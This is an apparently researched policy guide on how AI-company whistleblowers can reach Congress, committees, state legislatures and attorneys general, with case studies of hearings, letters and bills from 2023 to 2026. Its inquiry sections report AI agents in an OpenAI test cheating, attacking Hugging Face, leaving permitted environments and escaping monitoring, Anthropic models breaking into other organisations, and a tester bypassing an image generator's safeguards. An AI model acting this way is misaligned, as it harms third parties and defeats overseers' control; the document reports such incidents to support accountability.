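The office of the employee's own representative or senator is usually the easiest to reach, and it has staff who help constituents. Those staff may know little about AI, though, and the office can do little more than write letters unless the member sits on a relevant committee.

Committees have investigators and can hold hearings. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee covers consumer products and much science policy, and a Judiciary subcommittee covers privacy and technology. The Homeland Security Committee covers cybersecurity and has a contact page for whistleblowers on its website. Each committee has separate staffs for the majority and the minority. The majority's staff can get a hearing scheduled, but an employee who talks only to one party may find the other suspicious later.

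Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden founded the Senate's Whistleblower Protection Caucus in 2015. The caucus is an informal group, so it can't issue subpoenas or hold official hearings, but its members' staff are used to protecting sources and can introduce an employee to the right committee. The House also has an Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which trains members' offices to handle whistleblower cases but does not investigate them.

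A member who fits more than one of these descriptions is the best choice. How long that member will hold the post also matters. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027. They will then chair its committees, and a new chair can drop a predecessor's inquiry or start one the predecessor refused.

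### The first talk with staff

The first call should come from the employee's lawyer, who can describe the problem to a committee investigator without naming the client or the company. The lawyer can ask who will see the notes, whether the staff will tell the other political party's staff, and whether they will warn the employee before they contact the company. The employee has to take the answers largely on trust, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress. An employee whose name came out at a hearing would probably have no claim against the member who revealed it.

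Congressional staff deal with many subjects and may have half an hour for this one. It helps to bring two pages containing:

- a dated account that separates what the employee saw from what others told them;
- the demand made inside the company, and the answer;
- a list of the records that would settle the matter, and who holds them;
- anything that counts against the employee's view; and
- two or three questions for the company.

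The employee can hold back confidential records until the lawyer has advised on whether and how to share them. A senator's question can also reveal who supplied the information. If only four people have seen a log and the senator asks for it by name, the company can narrow its search to those four. In the earlier example of a company that monitored only 62% of its agents' runs, the senator could ask, "What share of agent runs did you monitor in each week of September, and who approved any training that began during that time?" The company can answer this from its records, and the question doesn't reveal that anyone supplied the figure.

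Most disclosures should begin as confidential briefings, because staff can check the facts and the employee can still decide to go no further. Public testimony puts the evidence on the record but ends the employee's anonymity, and hearings are poor places to explain anything complicated. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, describes a 2025 House hearing on AI where members talked mostly about China, and one member who raised superintelligence left no time for an answer. An employee who testifies can ask for a "friendly" subpoena, which makes it harder for the company to sue over a broken confidentiality agreement because the law compelled the testimony.

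Hickok and Rotenberg object to closed sessions. In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine private forums on AI, which gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. The Senate published no full record, and the report that followed emphasized new funding and included little about guardrails. The objection is persuasive when executives are describing their companies' safeguards, but weaker when the speaker is an employee who could lose a job and whose private briefing might supply questions for a public hearing.

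### What a lawmaker can do next

The table ranks a lawmaker's tools from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it can achieve | Whose support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Asks for answers by a date; the company may ignore it | Any one member |
| Hearing invitation | Public testimony, usually under oath, if the person agrees to come | The chair, though the minority can usually choose a witness |
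| Transcribed interview | Hours of private questions from staff, if the person agrees; lying is a crime | Usually the chair |
| Subpoena | Compels testimony or documents | The chair or a committee vote, depending on the rules; punishing defiance as contempt takes a vote of the full chamber |
| Bill | Binds every company it covers, if it becomes law | One member to introduce it; to pass, majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate |

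Members of Congress can put a private complaint on the public record by writing to the company. In July 2024, after employees said OpenAI had rushed its safety tests, five senators wrote to ask whether it would keep its promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research, and set a deadline of 13 August (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety across the whole company over several years. This was vaguer than the promise to Jan Leike's team, but it gave the senators a new statement to hold the company to. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's restrictive contracts. He had obtained a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he could use it without the whistleblowers having to appear in public.

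The minority party can't usually issue a subpoena on its own, but it can sometimes force a vote on one. In July 2025 Democrats on a House oversight subcommittee moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and won 8 to 2 because three Republicans joined them. Such votes are rare, but this one shows why an employee should look for at least one sympathetic member in each party.

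### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, took his safety concerns to almost every available recipient in a little over three months. He had tested Microsoft's Copilot Designer, an image generator that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, in his own time and found a way around some of its safeguards. CNBC reported that the images he obtained included sexualized women in violent scenes and teenagers with assault rifles.

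| Date | Recipient | What he wanted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Microsoft | The product withdrawn until it was safer | Acknowledged his concerns, kept the product on sale and referred him to OpenAI |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The flaw fixed | None that he received; OpenAI later said his method did not bypass its safety systems |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI's board, in an open letter on LinkedIn | DALL-E 3 suspended | None known from the board; Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and he did |
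| 30 January 2024 | Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Washington's attorney general | A government system for reporting AI risks, with protection for employees who use it | Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee met him; no public action by the others is known |
| 6 March 2024 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A public warning about the product | Confirmed receipt and declined to comment |
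| 6 March 2024 | Microsoft's board | An independent review of how the company handles reports of AI incidents | None known from the board; a spokesperson said Microsoft was committed to addressing employees' concerns |

By 8 March, two days after CNBC published Jones's findings, Microsoft was blocking prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty" and warning users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. The tool also refused to draw children as assassins with assault rifles. It still produced bloody scenes for the prompt "car accident" and drew Disney characters. Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, but it had not done so.

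The change probably owed more to publicity than to Congress. By the time a national broadcaster showed the public what the tool could draw, Jones had complained internally for about three months and his letter to the senators was five weeks old. Still, Cantwell was the right senator to write to, because she represented his state and chaired the Commerce Committee, whose staff he later met. The timing may also have helped, since he sent the letter within days of the spread of fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift, which made the danger easy to understand.

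His evidence was unusually easy to check because anyone with the app could type the same prompts. Microsoft and OpenAI both denied that his technique got past their filters, but a reporter could judge from the results. A safety lead worried about an unreleased model can't offer a congressional staffer the same test and has to rely on documents or other witnesses.

### The September 2024 hearing

On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from four former insiders. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican.

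William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. He testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also cited OpenAI's finding that its new model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He asked for independent testing of AI systems and for protected ways for employees to report dangers to the government.

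Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Sam Altman, told the senators that outsiders badly underestimated how seriously the leading companies took the goal of artificial general intelligence, and that some people inside thought it could be a few years away. She asked Congress for:

- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI;
- research on how to measure what AI systems can do;
- independent audits;
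- whistleblower protection;
- more technical experts in government; and
- clearer rules on who is liable for harm.

Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her in 2021, and by 2024 she worked at Hugging Face. She described incentives that reward staff more for launching products than for foreseeing how people might misuse them. She wanted companies to analyse their training data and models more rigorously and to document the results.

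Saunders gave the senators the most to investigate. They could have asked OpenAI when the security weaknesses existed, how many people had access and when the company fixed them. Toner and Mitchell mostly offered informed judgements about how companies behave. These were useful for writing rules but harder to turn into questions for one company. All of them had already left the companies they described. Former employees can speak more freely, but they can't report on current tests.

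### Greg Casar's letters to OpenAI

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has questioned OpenAI more persistently than perhaps any other member of Congress. On 10 August 2026, he and 28 other House Democrats asked the company for the logs of the Hugging Face incident and answers to more than 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). He has written to the company two more times.

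| Date of letter | Main requests | Deadline | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | The incident logs; how often models had reached the internet without permission; whether anyone had warned the company | 24 August | A partial reply on 31 August, without the logs |
| 2 September | The questions OpenAI had not answered | 15 September | None made public |
| 29 October | What the three dismissed researchers had shared, and why that justified dismissal; a promise not to fire whistleblowers | 13 November | None made public |

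OpenAI's August reply referred Casar to reports that it had already published or allowed others to write. Casar (2026) objected that the outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. He listed unanswered questions, including whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests and how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework before the evaluation began. These are good questions because OpenAI must either answer them from its records or admit that it has no such records.

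Casar's first letter asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company of the risk. OpenAI's reply left out the two employees' e-mails about monitoring. The company may have read the question narrowly, but a committee could have put it to an executive in person and followed up. The federal law on false statements to Congress is aimed mainly at formal committee inquiries, so a company that gives an individual member an incomplete answer probably takes little legal risk.

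Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats also asked OpenAI in the October letter whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

Casar also wrote to Anthropic about its own models' break-ins at other organisations. His office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complains that the company failed to fully answer most of his questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments. Both companies could safely give incomplete answers, and they reacted in much the same way.

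Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, which can investigate almost any subject, but in 2026 Republicans controlled the House and its subpoenas. On the day of his first letter to OpenAI, he and 18 other members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. No such hearing is known to have followed, though Johnson and President Trump met privately with AI executives on 29 September.

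California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need anyone's vote to subpoena OpenAI. On 1 October he announced that he had issued an investigative subpoena to the company, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. His later lawsuit cites OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control, a figure like the one Casar had requested in August. It is not clear that the subpoena produced the admission, but an employee with evidence of such incidents has good reason to consider a state attorney general as well as Congress.

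### Josh Hawley's inquiry

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more formal power than Casar because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he sent Altman a six-page letter opening an investigation. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that he asked 16 questions, requested a wide range of documents and set a deadline of 1 October. He cited Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

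The public warnings seem to have affected the timing, but Hawley took most of his evidence from reports on the Hugging Face incident. He called OpenAI reckless for letting its tests continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the outside investigators had not determined when OpenAI learned of the misbehavior. His charge is better supported by OpenAI's own report, in which the company admits that an internal team saw the agents' notes in May. He also complained that the investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

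An OpenAI spokesman said publicly that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. OpenAI is not publicly known to have answered the 16 questions. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) said the company was unlikely to comply and called the inquiry a mild concession to public opposition. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but so far little has happened to contradict the article.

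Hawley invited Altman to the 30 September hearing, and Altman declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings don't replace sworn testimony, because the public can't compare what executives say in them with the logs.

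Without Altman, the senators depended on people outside the company. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluator METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort to cheat (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a form that people could not fully understand. Daniel Kokotajlo, the only former OpenAI employee on the panel, had left more than two years earlier. None of the witnesses could say what executives had known or decided in June.

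An employee who had been present might have filled that gap, even in a confidential interview before the hearing, and so might a subpoena. Senate committees often let a chair issue a subpoena if the senior minority member agrees. That member was Andy Kim, a Democrat who told the hearing that voluntary commitments were not enough. Hawley is not known to have tried to issue one. Several of his fellow Republicans worried more about falling behind China than about OpenAI's conduct, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

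### The New York City Council's subpoena

A city council got further than Congress in making companies answer in public. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath at the council's AI safety hearing on 5 October. The council subpoenaed the fifth company it wanted to hear from, SpaceXAI, the new name of Elon Musk's xAI. The other four may have agreed partly because they could expect a subpoena if they refused.

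SpaceXAI answered the subpoena with a letter saying that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. City officials threatened to ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company testified on 16 October. Council members had planned to ask about data privacy, safeguards and protection for whistleblowers. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, afterwards called the testimony "simply unacceptable", BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports. A subpoena can get an executive to testify, but members still need precise questions, which an insider can help to write.

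Coxon testified at the October hearing, which lasted nearly ten hours. He said companies did not know how to stop models from developing goals of their own, and that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI (The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*). This was again mostly judgement, but because the companies appeared on the same day, council members could put his criticism to their representatives under oath.

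Congress has at least as much legal power to compel testimony as a city council, but Menin led her council and wanted the hearing, whereas Casar was in the minority and Hawley's party was divided. The council has less say than Congress over how companies in California train their models, so the legislature most willing to hold a hearing may not be the most useful one for an employee to approach.

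### Why appeals to Congress fail

Some appeals go to the wrong committee, or to none. On 31 July 2026, Public Citizen and dozens of other groups urged Congress to investigate the Hugging Face incident immediately in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). They addressed it to every member, so no particular chair had to answer it. This is a reasonable way to build public pressure, but an employee who needs help should write to one committee and explain why the matter belongs there. A complaint about containment might go to a homeland security committee, and a complaint about false claims to customers might go to a commerce committee.

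Congressional staff drop claims that they can't verify. They can rarely test an unreleased model, and a member of Congress who repeats a false accusation in public will be slower to trust the next whistleblower. An employee who can't safely provide a document can still identify it to staff, or find a second person who saw the same thing.

A request is also weaker if its sponsors all come from one party, especially the minority party. Only Democrats signed Casar's letters to OpenAI. Ten days before Casar first wrote, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, had jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the incident (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). They asked for less than Casar did, but a company has more reason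 to cooperate with a chair who may be able to call a hearing or seek a subpoena. Bipartisan support takes time to arrange and may require milder wording, so it makes sense to settle the two or three essential questions first and let the members disagree about everything else.

Finally, an employee may ask for something no committee can do, such as order a company to postpone Monday's training run, reinstate a dismissed researcher or make a model safe. Casar's request that OpenAI commit to guardrails guaranteeing "no recurrence" has a similar weakness, because no developer could honestly give that guarantee. A committee can, however, ask for the monitoring logs from a particular week, invite the executive who approved the run, and record the refusal if the company provides neither.

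## What lawmakers have done with insiders' warnings

Warnings from AI company staff have led to several hearings and many bills, but few laws. News reports often don't distinguish between public attention, an official inquiry, a new bill, a vote on it, and a law. An inquiry can uncover facts and embarrass a company, but only a law gives a safety lead new rights or gives every developer new duties.

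It is often hard to tell whether a warning caused any of these results. The best evidence is a lawmaker citing the insiders or a bill containing something they asked for. Timing is weaker evidence because bills take months to draft, so one that appears a week after a famous resignation was probably already under way.

### From the 2024 Senate hearing to California's SB 53

Congress passed no law in response to the September 2024 hearing at which William Saunders, Helen Toner and other former insiders testified, but the hearing may have contributed to a later bill. Saunders had asked for protected ways to report dangers to the government, and eight months after the hearing Josh Hawley, the senior Republican there, was among the first sponsors of a bill to create them.

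California's legislature went further that year by passing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and would have protected whistleblowers. More than 100 current and former AI company employees urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but their letter came after the legislature had voted, so it can't explain the bill's passage. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo publicly criticized OpenAI for opposing the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

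Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and the recommendations in their June 2025 report included protecting whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the rules on safety frameworks after the report. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter to congressional leaders, refers to state safeguards that whistleblowers "have helped push forward" by exposing AI's worst risks. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, also signed this one, so they were partly judging their own influence. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which resembles part of what the Right to Warn letter had demanded, so insiders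 probably influenced the law's whistleblower provisions. Their effect on the rest of the law is harder to separate from that of the experts, the companies and Wiener's persistence.

### The progress of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the clearest link to insiders' warnings. In 2024, after OpenAI staff complained about the company's restrictive contracts, Grassley wrote to the company about them. He was still citing those contracts to argue for the bill when he introduced it in May 2025. Whistleblower Network News quotes him as saying that such agreements inhibit "people that know something's wrong coming to Congress".

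Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred his bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, so he could not schedule a hearing or committee vote on it. Later in 2025, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. They argued that insiders' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no committee vote or other action since the referral thirteen months earlier. The bill had six cosponsors, one more than at the start.

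In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt must have failed, since the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector. The Congressional Record, the official transcript, would show any objection made on the floor, but senators can also block a request privately by telling their party's leaders in advance that they would object. Grassley helped write a 2011 rule that requires senators to disclose such holds, though they have found ways around it.

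Nobody has publicly established who stopped Grassley's bill or why, so its supporters can't tell whether different wording would satisfy the objector. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a different AI bill in the same week, but this is not evidence that he blocked Grassley's.

Even if the request had succeeded, the bill would still have had to go to the House, which had already left Washington until after the elections. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. If it lapses, a member would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

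### The weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, lawmakers had already proposed most of the AI bills they debated that month. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. They later split it up and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would mainly require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent review. Also on 23 July, two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence.

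One bill came the day after Coxon's resignation, but its sponsors, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, cited the Hugging Face incident as the reason for it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Coxon's warning seems to have had more effect on the demand for votes. By 15 September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The next day, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards.

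Johnson had said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House left that week, cancelling nearly two weeks of votes because Republicans wanted to campaign, according to the Associated Press's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). The House therefore had less than two weeks to respond to Coxon before recessing until November.

The Senate stayed until the end of the month but had little time for AI safety. Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a narrow bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections. Republican leaders used some of the last votes on bills about stock trading by members of Congress and the electricity costs of data centers. The data center bill had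 passed the House 417 to 3 but fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Democrats objected that it was optional for regulators, and knew that passing it could help its sponsor in a close race for re-election.

On 29 September, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar confirmed that their talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled. The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in healthcare and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz may have objected because he preferred to keep the subject for the bill he was negotiating, but that is a guess.

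The third event was at the White House, where President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. A safety lead who reported a breach would therefore usually have legal protection only if the company had also misled investors about it or had included the promise in its safety framework.

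### The Nvidia scandal

After the elections on 3 November, a scandal about computer chips took up much of Washington's attention. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace it to a New York Times report on 29 October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. Axios published its account of dangerous unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI the next day.

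An AI company employee might turn to several of the senators who promised to investigate Nvidia. Ron Wyden co-founded the Senate's whistleblower caucus, Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Chris Coons is a sponsor of Grassley's bill. The time their staff spend on chip licences leaves less for a safety lead's evidence.

The scandal was partly a distraction, but it also concerned AI and strengthened a push for tighter controls on chip exports, which the leaders of both parties in the House wanted to add to the annual defense bill. Members could agree quickly because the proposal was directed at China and supporters of the controls had already drafted several versions. They had no comparable agreement on safety testing.

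### Delays from the calendar and from disagreement

Congress held few votes in the autumn because of the elections, but that does not explain why its members had no agreed AI safety bill to vote on. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said that any committee vote would have to wait until the period between the elections and the new Congress.

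Before the Senate left, the four main negotiators of a bill on energy permits, two from each party, published an agreed text, while Cruz and Klobuchar had nothing similar ready. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* reports that the negotiators did not expect the elections to affect the bill's prospects. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill on 9 November, the day it returned. The recess delayed the bill by about six weeks.

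| Proposal | Where it stopped | Part played by the calendar | Part played by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No committee vote; unanimous consent failed in late September | Large at the end: the House had already left | Unknown, since nobody has named the objector |
| FRONTIER Act | Waiting for a hearing in a House committee | Large at first: Obernolte could hope for a hearing only in November | Large: its treatment of state laws |
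| Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | No agreed text | Small | Large, as Cruz acknowledged |
| Warner's bill | Cruz objected on 29 September | Some: it was the last week before the recess | At least one senator objected |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Introduced in September | Small: it had no realistic prospect of a quick vote | Very large: few members accept a ban |

Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted stricter AI rules, but that opinions varied widely within each party.

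The most basic disagreement is over the size of the risk. Sanders says superintelligence could overthrow the government, in which case a kill switch controlled by a company would not be enough. Trump calls the danger a hoax, which would make even the FRONTIER Act unnecessary. Insiders could help narrow this disagreement with evidence, but most of Coxon's testimony was judgement, and a senator who doubts the danger can find other experts who agree.

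Members also disagree about China. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that competition with China was the argument he heard against safety rules. The argument has some merit, since an American law can slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones. It is weaker against a whistleblower law, which requires no delay, and weaker still against rules that prevent the theft of models. Liccardo wants to let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests.

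### Pre-emption

The most persistent legislative dispute is over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but the override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft left in place state rules on how people use AI, as well as general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 consists largely of such duties.

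There is a reasonable case for one national standard, because a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, and fifty different reporting forms would not make the model safer. Trump made a similar argument in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration presented the order as necessary for competing with China, and that governors and lawmakers of both parties objected.

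Opponents of pre-emption argue that states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The signatories of the joint letter, including Kokotajlo, also argue that pre-emption would weaken whistleblower protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so a federal law that abolished state safety duties would remove much of what employees can lawfully report. The signatories supported Grassley's bill but refused to accept it in exchange for pre-emption, because staff would then have "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".

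This argument is very strong against a plain ban on state laws but less strong against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace those laws with federal duties. Employees in California could report breaches of those duties under the state's general whistleblower law, and Grassley's bill would cover such reports too. Employees would still be worse off if the federal duties were weaker than California's, or if a court ruled that the federal law also displaced SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic dangers. A sentence in the federal bill preserving all state whistleblower protections would remove the second risk.

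Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to meet some of these objections. In the version she outlined on 19 November, the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter ones, so developers would lose the uniform standard that made the original bill attractive to them. She would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She might then lose the Republican support she needs to make any version law.

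### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January 2027 they can schedule hearings, choose which bills reach the floor and issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that somebody would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. Such an investigation could finally get OpenAI to produce the logs that Casar requested in August. So far, though, Democrats have only promised to investigate, as incoming chairs often do.

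Passing a law will be harder than sending a subpoena. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. All the Democrats would have to vote to override, along with 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Grassley's bill has a better chance of passing than most because a Republican wrote it. Congress could also add it to a defense or spending bill that the president would find awkward to veto, as members have tried to do with the chip controls.

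It isn't clear how much of the Democrats' mandate concerns safety. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. Voters who are angry about their electricity bills may have no opinion on whether OpenAI monitors its agents. New members could reasonably decide to deal with data centers first.

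Committees may also compete for control of the subject. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been filed as one bill. Eleven bills taken from it cleared the Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the floor, and the safety rules were pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one because it could take work away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

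A special panel would give whistleblowers one obvious place to go and could hire investigators who understand AI. But House panels of this kind usually can't send bills to the floor, so even if a warning led to an excellent report, any legislation might still depend on the existing committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them, though like other caucuses it can't compel anyone to answer its questions.

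Some of the bills planned for 2027 could affect safety leads as much as a whistleblower law would. Cantwell wants developers to promptly report losses of control, failures of critical safeguards and other serious incidents. If Congress made this a legal duty, an employee who reported a concealed incident would be reporting a breach of the law. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. That would give a safety lead a strong reason to refuse an improper order, but it might also make someone who had already followed one afraid to speak up. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January and has proposed federal AI whistleblower protections.

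### Action in the states

States can act faster than Congress, partly because most have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule and one party often controls the whole government. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month that Trump issued his order against state AI laws. Trahan's office also counts Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

State bills can fail too, as one did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and face lawsuits from whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. The letter probably contributed a good deal to the bill's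 defeat, though the senate might have rejected it anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. AI may not have decided that race, but opposing the White House on the issue evidently did not stop him from winning.

The November elections gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State attorneys general can subpoena companies and sue them without waiting for a legislature to act, as California's did after the Hugging Face incident. But they need a state law to enforce, and a strict federal pre-emption rule could override some of those laws.

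### Frances Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook are a good test of how much a warning can achieve, because she had almost every advantage that AI insiders lack. She had thousands of internal documents, including the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in September 2021. Haugen appeared on national television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. The danger was easy to understand, and members of both parties were sympathetic.

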